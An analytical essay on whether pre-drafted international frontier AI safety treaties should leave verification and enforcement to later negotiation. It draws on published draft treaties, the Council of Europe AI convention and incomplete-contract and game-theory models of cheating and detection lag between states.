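# Should frontier AI safety agreements drafted in advance leave enforcement incomplete?

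## What is a pre-drafted AI safety agreement, and what can it leave out?

An AI safety agreement is a set of promises about AI systems that could cause severe harm. Some are treaties between states, and others are commitments that a company makes to a government. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their drafters worry mainly about attackers using AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and about humans losing control of AI systems.

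A pre-drafted AI safety agreement is a treaty text that researchers or institutes write while governments are still uninterested or unwilling, so that negotiators have something to start from if political will appears. The drafters can set out what the parties must do, how others will check that they do it, who will judge a suspected breach and what the consequences will be. Or they can specify the obligations and leave some of the rest for governments to negotiate after signing. Leaving things out may bring signatures sooner, but it may also produce a treaty that changes very little.

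### Why people draft before governments ask

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, published one of the fullest drafts in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They wrote it because leaders who suddenly want to act will need measures they can negotiate and adopt quickly. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists some events that could create the political will: an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers.

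A crisis shortens the time for negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I, their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, on and off for nine years, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a second version of the MIRI text. After an AI disaster, ministers will not want to wait that long. Researchers can do part of the work in advance by writing definitions, looking for precedents and working out what an inspector would need to see. They cannot do the bargaining, since only governments know what they would give up and in return for what. Early drafting is therefore most useful for the technical parts of an agreement, of which verification is the most technical.

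Scher and colleagues also have a non-political reason to hurry. Their scheme depends on few companies being able to make advanced AI chips. The longer governments wait, they argue, the more likely it becomes that chips spread, supply-chain bottlenecks loosen, or AI systems speed up AI research, and some such developments would rule out reliable monitoring. The same argument counts against trusting an old draft. A text that would have worked in 2025 may be out of date by the time a crisis prompts anyone to use it, and its numbers will probably be the first part to become outdated.

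### The four parts of an agreement

A pre-drafted agreement might include this clause, invented here as an example: *Each party shall ensure that no company on its territory releases a frontier AI model until the company has tested whether the model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon.* It specifies who must act, what they must do and by when.

A testing requirement alone gives other governments no way to learn whether companies run the tests. To verify this, the parties might require each company to file its test records with an international secretariat and let inspectors repeat a sample of the tests.

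Now suppose the inspectors find that a company tested an early version of its model and released a later one. The company's government calls the difference trivial, but neighbouring governments disagree. A compliance procedure for resolving such disputes sets out which body hears the complaint, who may bring it, how long the accused government has to answer and how the members vote. The body may also offer help, because a government can fail to comply for lack of trained testers as easily as from bad faith.

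Finally, the agreement may set consequences for a breach, such as the loss of a government's vote or its access to shared research. Rival states may also respond in ways the agreement doesn't specify, by restricting chip exports to the offender or by no longer testing their own models. A treaty with no penalties can therefore still be enforced to some extent, though nobody can say in advance how much.

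The parts of an agreement depend on one another. A committee without verification has only accusations to judge by, and if there is no committee, each government judges its rivals for itself. The wording of the duty matters as much, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a test before a release date, but nobody can check whether it "develops AI responsibly".

### Four ways to leave a part incomplete

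Suppose the negotiators accept the duty to test and cannot agree on who will check.

Drafters can state the duty in the treaty and say nothing about verification. A government that suspects a breach can then complain through its embassy or publish what its intelligence services know, and after a serious breach the general law of treaties may let it suspend its own performance. No party has promised to negotiate anything further. The silence can also hide a disagreement, with one delegation believing that inspections are still to come and another that it has avoided them.

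Vague wording, such as *"Each party shall take appropriate measures to show that testing is adequate,"* looks better in a press release, but one government might hand over full test records and another a one-page letter, and both could argue that they comply. The meaning may become clearer over time if the treaty gives some body the power to interpret it.

Negotiators can use an enabling clause to acknowledge the gap and promise to fill it: *At its first meeting, the conference of the parties shall adopt rules for inspecting test records.* How reliable this promise is depends on the deadline and the voting rule. A two-thirds majority can overrule a reluctant government, but if the rules need consensus, that government can block inspections for years while all parties remain formally bound to test.

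Finally, the negotiators can write the inspection rules in full, down to the number of inspectors and the days of notice, and put them in an annex that takes effect later, say when ten parties including the United States and China have accepted it. Everyone can then see what acceptance would involve, companies can start keeping the right records, and a secretariat can train inspectors. The agreement still lacks the parties' consent to these rules, which they may never give, and an annex about AI testing can become outdated in the meantime.

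Real drafts mix these. *A Draft of a Treaty* leaves details such as the precise definition of an AI chip to annexes, most of which are unwritten. Since the conference of the parties would adopt the annexes on the recommendation of an executive council, an unwritten annex works much like an enabling clause. A power to update a number is different, because if the text names the person who may change a threshold and the body that must approve the change, the parties have already settled how to respond to future developments.

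### What the AI drafts settle

MIRI's text leaves the least unspecified. It measures AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Each party would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. By MIRI's account, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the ban would stop companies from repeating training runs they had already completed. Treaty scholars would say the agreement has great depth, meaning that it would require the parties to change a lot.

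Much of the rest of the agreement covers verification. Governments would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. A technical body would track the production and sale of new chips, and any party could request an inspection at short notice. A party asked about a suspected breach would have five days to respond. If the agreement's executive council confirms a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties could use targeted cyber or military force against a facility developing superintelligence.

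All four parts, then, are present on paper, but the voting rule weakens one of them. In the version that MIRI summarises, the executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by unanimous consent. Unless the rule makes an exception for the accused, either country could block a finding against itself. The drafters seem to expect this, since they also commit both countries to checking on each other with their own intelligence services. *A Draft of a Treaty* has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among regions. A simple majority can approve an inspection, so no single state could block one. But neither version can settle whether the United States or China would accept inspectors sent by a majority of 15, because that depends on their governments.

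*A Draft of a Treaty* calls its own numbers guesses and says that a real treaty might well omit such details. It cites as precedent the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which left the specifics of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper considers verification indispensable but does not insist that all of it belongs in the treaty.

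*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and presents a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty specifies who does the checking and what they may do, but leaves open which risks count as unacceptable. The obstacle to defining them is as much scientific as political. Scholefield and colleagues report that a small change in how testers phrase a question can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's institute does not believe its tests can certify a system as safe. The proposals they reviewed also differ on the compute threshold, with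 the highest, 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the lowest, 10²¹.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would deliberately leave more for later. They propose a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on aims and institutions first and add detailed duties in later treaties called protocols. The convention would contain an objective, a list of principles and a conference of the parties. To get agreement quickly, they suggest leaving any further institutions to the protocols. The first protocol would deal with public safety and could sort AI systems into four tiers of risk, from those that need no common rules to those that nobody may build. States would have to cooperate with verification, but they say the monitoring and enforcement procedures still need to be developed. They want the convention and the first protocol adopted as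 soon as possible, which would keep the gap between the two short if governments managed it.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favor the two-step method but warn that, used in the usual way, it could make a framework convention on AI as ineffective as many of its predecessors. They propose a hybrid convention with a wide scope. On issues where states already agree, it would contain specific duties and the means to implement them from the first day. Only contested issues would wait for protocols. Drafters would then decide what to postpone for each duty separately, which is more useful than deciding for the treaty as a whole. Finding the points of agreement is difficult, because states may agree that companies should test dangerous models but disagree about letting foreigners see the results.

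| Text | Duty | Verification | Compliance procedure | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, inspections | Two-member council, by unanimity | Sanctions, up to targeted force |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Similar limits, offered as guesses | Similar, with annexes mostly unwritten | Fifteen-member council, by majority | "Protective Actions" by the parties |
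| Scholefield and colleagues | Oversight above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and governance | AI safety institutes judge the risk | A pause in development |
| Villalobos and Maas | Specific where states agree, otherwise in protocols | Same split | Same split | Same split |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Principles first, safety duties in a protocol | Duty to cooperate, methods to be developed | Adjudication body suggested for the protocol | To be developed |
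| Council of Europe (2024) | Broad duties, with exemptions for security and defence | Reports by the parties | Conference of the parties | Remedies in national law |

### The treaty that states have signed

The last row of the table is a treaty drafted by governments rather than researchers, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It gives some idea of what governments will sign when they write the text themselves.

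Much of its wording is vague in the sense described above. Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", but each party decides what is adequate. The preamble mentions further instruments that "may" supplement the convention but does not require anyone to write them. Signatories also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, the European Union declared that it would do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures".

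Governments also excluded a good deal from the convention. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption matters a great deal for frontier AI because the training runs that worry MIRI take place before release.

The Council of Europe text provides for follow-up through a conference of the parties and a duty to report. As the negotiations ended, Global Partners Digital (2024), a group that works on human rights and technology, pointed out that the method for assessing AI systems would not be binding, and that states would have to consider bans or moratoria but would not have to impose any. The group expected levels of protection to differ between countries as a result.

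Even so, the convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. The treaty takes effect at the start of the first month after a three-month wait, so if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the earliest date would be 1 April 2027. The research project ENSURED, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's value to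 depend on whether countries outside Europe also ratify it.

The convention's slow progress is evidence against the idea that light obligations bring quick results. Governments can interpret nearly all of its obligations to suit themselves, yet after more than two years it is still not in force. Vague terms may have helped to collect signatures, but they have not sped up ratification.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

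At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That month, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal work on AI regulation in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. The White House also signed up company executives that month to an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

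On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

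Guterres has therefore put verification on the agenda from the start, but he has not begun a negotiation. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes the call as a request to open discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to carry it through. A year is very little time to write inspection rules from scratch. If governments take the deadline seriously, they will borrow from existing texts or sign an incomplete agreement, and quite possibly do both.

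### Can the details wait?

Those who want AI treaty talks to begin now argue that a clear common goal is enough to start with, and that the parties can work out the rules as they negotiate. Opponents of a treaty often object that nobody knows what the rules would be, and advocates reply that governments hardly ever know this at the outset. Two countries open trade talks because both want more trade, and each learns during the talks what the other will not accept. Nuclear arms control developed in the same way, through separate treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals, all motivated by a shared wish to avoid nuclear war. The ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons under international control all at once, failed. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same goal and a different method, and more than twenty years passed before states agreed on a treaty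 against proliferation.

The history supports this argument less than its supporters suggest. They admit that the world was lucky that countries built nuclear weapons so slowly. They also discuss the pandemic treaty. Governments began negotiating it in 2021 with little agreement on its contents, and it ended with few firm commitments. Supporters blame the lack of a shared vision, but leaving details open may equally have let governments put off finding out that they wanted different things.

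The opposing view is that a text without verification commits nobody. Two governments might promise to stop training above some limit. Both would rather stop together than race, but each most fears stopping alone. If neither can see what the other is doing in its data centres, signing does not reduce that fear, and a cautious government will keep training or prepare to. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that, with so little trust between the parties, each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

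"Commits nobody" is too strong if taken literally. A treaty duty can become national law, which a country's own regulators and courts can then apply to companies. States also monitor each other without permission, by satellite and espionage. But spying is a weaker substitute for agreed inspection with AI than it was with missiles because, as MIRI notes, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

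Both camps think an agreement can succeed only with verification. Those who would start now ask that verification be possible, while their opponents want the parties to have accepted it before anyone is bound. A pre-drafted text can do much to show that verification is possible, but governments themselves have to accept verification. If they sign first and negotiate inspections afterwards, none of them will know in the meantime what the others are training.

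## Why would careful drafters leave a term out?

Business contracts have gaps too, even when both sides hire good lawyers and a court will enforce what they write. Since the 1980s economists have tried to explain why with the theory of incomplete contracts, which details what a drafter gains and loses by leaving something out. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists the usual reasons: the parties cannot foresee everything that may happen, they could foresee it but would spend too much describing it, or a court could not check the facts on which a term depends. Tirole points out that governments also rely on such gaps. The US State Department's job is to promote the country's long-range security and well-being, but nobody has listed what it should do in each situation.

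### Rigidity and discretion

A contract has to describe circumstances and behaviour, and each description costs something to write. Battigalli and Maggi (2002) show in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* that the best contract may therefore have two kinds of gap: rigidity, where the duties change too little when circumstances change, and discretion, where the text describes the required behaviour in too little detail.

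The AI texts contain both rigid terms and terms that leave discretion. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is rigid because, unless amended, it stays the same even as developers learn to get more ability out of each operation. The Council of Europe's requirement of "adequate" oversight leaves discretion. A number that should change but doesn't is as much a gap as a vague adjective, even though exact numbers make a draft look complete.

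In Battigalli and Maggi's later model, from *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008), the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can write a new contract whenever they like. They can cover many contingencies in one long contract or write a series of short ones, each for the situation at hand. Each short contract adds another writing cost. Governments that left testing rules to an annual conference would face a similar cost each year.

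Henrik Horn, Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger applied the idea of writing costs to trade agreements. Governments could in principle make commitments on every policy that affects trade, including domestic subsidies and product rules, and make each commitment depend on economic conditions. If each added policy or condition makes the agreement harder to write, they may do better to cover a few policies with simple rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) roughly fits this pattern, with fixed ceilings on tariffs and considerable freedom over domestic policy. The drawback is that a government that cannot raise a tariff may protect the same industry with a subsidy. Similarly, an AI treaty that capped only training compute would encourage developers to improve their algorithms or use more computation when running the model.

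Someone still has to fill the gaps that drafters leave. In NBER's *Research Summary* (2011), Maggi notes that most WTO disputes concern vague provisions or matters the agreement doesn't cover, so the WTO's court may in effect be completing the agreement.

Drafting takes time and effort, which is a better excuse for gaps in a government's draft than in an institute's, because an institute can draft at leisure. The economist Eric Rasmusen describes another reason to leave a clause out. A negotiator may avoid proposing it because the other side may infer that he knows something. For example, a government that asks for rules on hidden data centres might reveal that it has found or built one. An institute has no such secrets, so it can propose the clause.

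### Who decides when the text is silent?

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start with a contract between a publisher and a printer for a fixed number of copies. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, but the contract doesn't mention one, so the owner of the printing press decides. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, the right to decide anything the contract hasn't explicitly assigned to someone else.

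In their model, two firms sign a contract and make investments that are worth most within the relationship. Later, once they know what needs deciding, they bargain over it. Both sides have the same information by then, so they can agree on whatever produces the most value. But the expectation of having to share the gains can discourage them from investing in the first place, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a printer could spend $60,000 on a press that is useful to only one publisher and would create gains of $100,000. If the two later split the gains evenly, the printer gets $50,000 and loses $10,000. Expecting this, the printer doesn't buy the press, although the pair would have been $40,000 better off if it had.

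States keep control over whatever a treaty leaves out, so a state that complies early can lose bargaining power before the missing terms are negotiated. Suppose a country stops its large training runs and moves its chips into monitored buildings before inspection rules are agreed. When talks on those rules begin, it has already made its concessions, and a rival can hold out for weaker inspections. A government that expects this will comply slowly or not at all. The risk is greatest for duties that are burdensome and hard to reverse. Keeping test records takes little effort, so a company or government that does it first gives up little.

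Drafters could try to prevent hold-up by writing the revision procedure into the contract, roughly as an enabling clause does. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) found severe limits on such procedures, because the parties can always rescind the old contract and negotiate a new one.

A written term can also cause hold-up. Bolton, discussing good faith in contracts, cites Benjamin Klein's argument that one party may use a court's strict enforcement of an imperfect clause to pressure the other. A government could use a badly chosen compute limit in the same way, by insisting on strict compliance when both sides know the limit no longer measures danger.

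### Does an unforeseeable future excuse a gap?

People who want to defer the details of an AI treaty often say that nobody can foresee what the technology will do. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that this alone does not explain why a contract would be incomplete. Economists' models of incomplete contracts assume that the parties choose their investments rationally, which requires some forecast of what they stand to gain or lose. If they can forecast these payoffs, they can write a contract about them and fill in the physical details later.

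In a simple example from Tirole's survey, a research unit hopes to invent something worth 100 to a customer, but neither can describe the invention in advance. They agree that the research unit will later describe a technique, which the customer may buy for 80 or refuse and pay nothing. The customer will buy a useful technique, since it is worth 100, and refuse a useless one, so the contract doesn't need to describe the invention.

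In Maskin and Tirole's more elaborate general version, one party announces which actions are possible and what each is worth to both sides, and the other accepts or challenges the announcement. A party that makes a false announcement or a false challenge pays a heavy fine, and a court can check whether a particular action is feasible. If the fines are large enough, neither party gains by lying, so in equilibrium neither pays one.

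The simple case fails if the parties can renegotiate. The customer can refuse a useful invention, pretend it is worthless and then bargain. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is 50, so a promise of 80 was never credible. Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could register the contract with an arbitrator and forbid changes, or agree that whichever of them reveals a secret second contract will be paid a large penalty. They also show that fines of random size can restore the result despite renegotiation if the parties dislike risk.

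One exception to their theorem is useful to drafters. Suppose a worker makes a widget that comes out blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't, and nobody cares about the colour. The contract can pay him for blue if the parties think of colour when they write it. If they don't, no later procedure can get them to reveal the colour, because by then neither party's preferences depend on it. Test logs are much like the widget's colour as evidence. Governments can postpone the rules for inspecting logs, but they should settle from the start what companies have to record.

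Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. The economist Peter Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, describes a later answer by Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka, in which parties leave gaps on purpose. In their account, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, so an extra clause may create new grievances. Maskin and Tirole accept that writing costs and renegotiation matter in practice. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls the literature's insights about ownership valuable and disputes only some of its foundations.

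The objection has some force for AI treaties. Governments that cannot describe the models of 2030 could still agree now on how much risk is acceptable and who will apply that standard. But Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties hold the same beliefs about how likely each payoff is. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI is mainly a danger or a prize, so they may lack even this more modest foresight.

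### When a gap improves the contract

The gaps discussed so far either save effort or result from a failure of foresight. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that a well-designed contract often needs a gap. If a court cannot verify some part of the parties' performance, it may be best to leave another part unspecified, even if a court could verify that part. Sanga (2017) explains the intuition that when part of one party's performance is unverifiable, the contract might give the other party discretion over its own performance.

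In an invented example, country A promises not to run a secret training project, and it buys chips from country B. B's spies would notice a secret project, but B could not prove it without exposing them. Anyone can count chip deliveries. Deliveries are worth 5 to A, and a secret project is worth 2. B gains 1 from supplying A if A is honest and loses 1 if A cheats.

If the treaty guarantees deliveries, A gets 5 by keeping its promise and 7 by breaking it, so A breaks it. If the treaty lets B decide whether to deliver, B supplies A if A keeps its promise and cuts it off otherwise. A then gets 5 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it, so A keeps it. The less complete treaty works better because B can act on what it knows without having to prove it.

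Some evidence suggests that people write contracts this way. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Sanga (2018) studied executives' contracts at S&P 500 companies. Sanga could not test the idea directly and therefore derived an equivalent prediction, that gaps are best when some terms are legally void. Companies paid severance in discretionary instalments only in California, which does not enforce agreements that stop an executive from joining a competitor. The companies could stop paying, which encouraged former executives to stay away from competitors. Employment contracts are very different from treaties, but a government that cannot prove a breach has a similar problem to a company that cannot sue.

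This result does not justify leaving out verification, because B can use its discretion over the consequence well only if it can see what A is doing. Otherwise, B might supply a cheat or cut off an honest partner on a rumour. Better verification also weakens the case for leaving the consequence to B's discretion. If inspectors could prove that a secret project existed, the treaty could guarantee deliveries on condition that they found none. Drafters should avoid unconditional guarantees of chips, shared research or anything else that another party might want to withhold.

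### What is missing between states

Most of these results depend on a court. Maskin and Tirole's procedure needs someone to collect fines, which in one version go to a third party, and nobody can collect a large fine from the United States or China against its will. Grossman and Hart's firms can rely on any bargain they make later, but a second agreement between states is as hard to enforce as the first. Their firms also have the same information when they bargain, but governments hide military projects from one another.

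Bernheim and Whinston's logic holds up better, since B can stop its own deliveries unaided. But a guarantee of deliveries would bind the seller in a contract between companies, whereas a state in B's position can stop deliveries whatever the treaty says, with some damage to its reputation. Leaving the matter open therefore adds less to its freedom to do so. The 2008 model by Battigalli and Maggi comes closer to the situation of states because it includes informal agreements that the parties enforce themselves, and the prospect of future dealings can partly replace a court.

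The theory fits an agreement between a government and an AI company much better. If the duty is in a statute or a binding contract, a court can enforce the written part and hold either side to a later amendment. With a voluntary pledge, the government is in roughly the same position as a state dealing with another state.

### When does signing first pay?

None of this establishes how long a gap can stay open before it does more harm than good. But Bolton and Faure-Grimaud explain in *Satisficing Contracts* why a gap can lead parties to sign sooner. In their model, parties need time to think about each transaction. A party with the right to decide a matter later can postpone thinking about it, so it has less reason to prolong the initial negotiation. Even so, the parties tend to settle conflicts at the outset.

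The trade-off fits in a short formula, offered here as an illustration and not as a result from the contract literature. Governments can sign a bare duty today, or negotiate for *d* more months and sign a text with enforcement included. The duty is worth *v* a month without enforcement and *w* a month with it, where *w* is larger. If they sign today, enforcement starts working after *T* months, the closing time. Add up the value until some distant month *H*, later than both *d* and *T*:

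Sign now: *vT* + *w*(*H* − *T*)

Wait: *w*(*H* − *d*)

Signing now is worth more when *wd* is greater than (*w* − *v*)*T*. Dividing by *w* gives the break-even condition:

*d* > (1 − *v*/*w*) × *T*

If the parties wait to sign, they lose the full value of the enforced duty for *d* months. If they sign early, they lose only the share of that value that enforcement would have added, but they lose it for *T* months. The table gives the closing time below which signing first is better.

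| Value of the bare duty as a share of the enforced one (*v*/*w*) | If enforcement would delay signing by 6 months | If it would delay signing by 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.2 | 7.5 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 48 months |
| 0.8 | 30 months | 120 months |

If the delay is 24 months, governments have two and a half years to add enforcement to a duty that achieves little without it, and ten years if the duty mostly works by itself. A duty to report incidents to a government that can already see most of them might belong near the bottom of the table. A ban on secret training runs belongs near the top, so governments have to settle its enforcement almost as fast after signing as they would have before.

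Suppose they never finish. Signing now then yields *v* every month for as long as the agreement matters, which beats waiting only if that period is shorter than *d*/(1 − *v*/*w*). With *d* at 24, that limit is again 30 months if *v*/*w* is 0.2 and 120 months if it is 0.8. Over twenty years, the bare duty is worth 48 months of full value at the lower ratio and 192 at the higher one. Waiting two years for the full agreement is worth 216, so waiting is better in both cases.

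Even a modest chance of failure greatly increases the average time the gap stays open. If the gap has a three-in-four chance of closing in 24 months and a one-in-four chance of staying open for the whole twenty years, it stays open for 78 months on average, more than three times the most likely duration. Signing first is then still better if *v*/*w* is 0.8, but worse if it is 0.2.

The formula leaves out a lot, including some considerations that favour signing. It assumes that waiting ends in a complete treaty, but the political will may vanish first and leave no treaty at all. It also counts every month equally. Discounting the future would favour signing now, because the benefits of signing come first. But if AI becomes more dangerous each year, the later months matter more, and an unenforced duty does worst in those months.

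It also assumes that both routes lead to the same duty, signatories and enforcement. Rules that governments add later may be weaker because the pressure has gone, or better because inspectors have learned something. *v* could also be negative if a promise without enforcement leads one side to relax while the other carries on. If *v*/*w* is −0.5, a 24-month delay allows only 16 months to close the gap.

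The most serious omission is that deferral may lengthen *T*. Before signature, a government that wants the duty can refuse to sign until it gets inspections. After signature, it has lost that leverage, and a government that dislikes inspections already has the credit for signing. Suppose negotiators expect the inspection rules to take 24 months whether they start before or after signature. At a *v*/*w* of 0.2, signing first looks slightly better. If the loss of leverage stretches those 24 months to 40, signing first is clearly worse, and nobody will know how long the rules will take until the treaty is in place.

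## Does weaker enforcement make agreement easier to reach?

The break-even condition assumes that negotiators who drop enforcement will finish sooner. They may not, because governments have less reason to trust each other when the text has no checks. But governments also agree more easily to promises they can break with little consequence. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects, mostly for arms control, trade and climate treaties.

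### What late detection costs

Suppose two governments agree to stop training more powerful AI models. In each period, each government either holds back or secretly trains. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both train, each gets 1. If only one trains, it gets 5 and the other gets less than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government gets more in any one period by training, whatever the other does. If there were only one period, both would train.

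Repetition gives each government something to lose. Say that each holds back until it catches the other cheating, and from then on trains for good. Restraint brings 3 in every period, while cheating brings 5 once and 1 ever after. The comparison depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff of 1 next period is worth today. It is low if leaders are impatient or doubt that the agreement will last. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

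3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

where the right-hand side is the cheat's average payoff, with later periods counting for less. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

If cheating goes undetected for *L* periods, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 0.5. When δ is 0.9, δᴸ is 0.53 for six periods and 0.48 for seven, so the longest lag that meets the condition is six periods.

If a period is three months, that is a year and a half. Governments that sign now and need two years to set up inspections leave a gap of eight periods. A government that cheats from the first day then gets an average payoff of about 3.3, compared with 3 for holding back. Each government can work out that the other would gain by cheating, so restraint fails at the start, however good the inspectors turn out to be.

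An agreement can tolerate a longer lag when its duties are less tempting to break. The table gives the longest tolerable lag, in periods, when restraint is still worth 3 and mutual training 1.

| Cheat's payoff per period | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

National intelligence agencies may detect cheating before inspectors arrive. If their chance of detecting it is the same in every period, restraint holds in the original example when that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or one in nine at a discount factor of 0.9. This is encouraging for treaties that rely on national intelligence at first. But intelligence agencies also raise false alarms, and Downs (1998) warns in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that these can set off a spiral of retaliation. Governments can avoid the spiral by demanding more evidence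 before they respond, though critics will accuse them of ignoring violations.

The example also assumes that retaliation will hurt the cheater. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that it may not if cheating now changes who is stronger later. If a secret training run gives the cheater a lead worth 3 or more in every later period, even after discovery, no discount factor makes restraint the better choice. This is a real possibility with AI systems that speed up AI research.

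Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement that would curb AI development early, when warning signs show dangerous abilities approaching faster than safeguards. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that keeping the deal is rational. Acting early would also limit how far a cheater could get ahead before anyone noticed.

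### Holding out for better terms

In the repeated game, the two governments already have a deal. Fearon adds an earlier stage in which they choose between two possible deals. Each state prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than none. For example, the United States might want a limit on training that preserves its lead, while China might want one that lets it catch up. Each holds out, though delay hurts it, until one accepts the other's choice. They then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal, and a state that cheats goes undetected for a fixed period.

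A long future makes the deal easier to enforce, for the reasons above. It also gives each side more reason to hold out, because the better deal will pay off for longer and a month's delay matters less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states have about a 63% chance of reaching agreement within a year, and the average wait is one year. If leaders discount by only 5%, the same formula gives about a 39% chance of agreement within a year and an average wait of two years.

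If the states expect neither deal to hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A state can accept the other's preferred deal at once, since it doesn't intend to keep it. Fearon expects such states to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not to negotiate at all. Leaving out enforcement can therefore end a standoff, but only because the terms no longer matter much.

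Deferring enforcement is different, because governments think the missing rules may arrive. If they are sure the rules will come, they will hold out over the wording of the duty now, since it matters as much as ever. If they are unsure, they will fight less over the duty now but harder later over the inspection rules that determine whether it has any effect, so the bargaining is mostly postponed.

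Deferring enforcement also moves the bargaining over it to a worse time, after the agreement is signed. In Fearon's model, when states are unsure how much the others suffer without a deal, the one that suffers less holds out longer and tends to win. After signature, the government that dislikes inspections is the one that suffers less, so deferral may add more time to the later negotiations than it saves before signing.

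Trade talks fit Fearon's account fairly well. Negotiators expected the results to bind them and bargained hard. In the Kennedy Round, they made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. A firm deadline can apparently break a standoff without weakening the text, and so can a shorter commitment, because states have less to gain by holding out over terms that will soon lapse. States might agree sooner to a two-year training limit with inspections than to a permanent one without them.

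The model allows only two possible deals, which is a severe restriction. When the parties can propose compromises and know each other's preferences, bargaining models usually produce agreement at once. Delay can return when they don't know each other's preferences, as is normal between rivals. In talks among many states, a government that holds out also risks seeing the others go ahead without it. But that threat is weak against the United States or China, since an agreement on frontier AI would be worth much less if either were missing.

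### Can a gap attract more members?

One well-known result seems to favour incomplete treaties. It starts from a pessimistic finding about who joins complete ones. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) derives that finding from a simple model. In a special case of the model, each country can cut its emissions by an amount *x* at a cost of *x*²/2, and each unit it cuts is worth 1 to every other country. Members of a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member's cut equals the number of other members.

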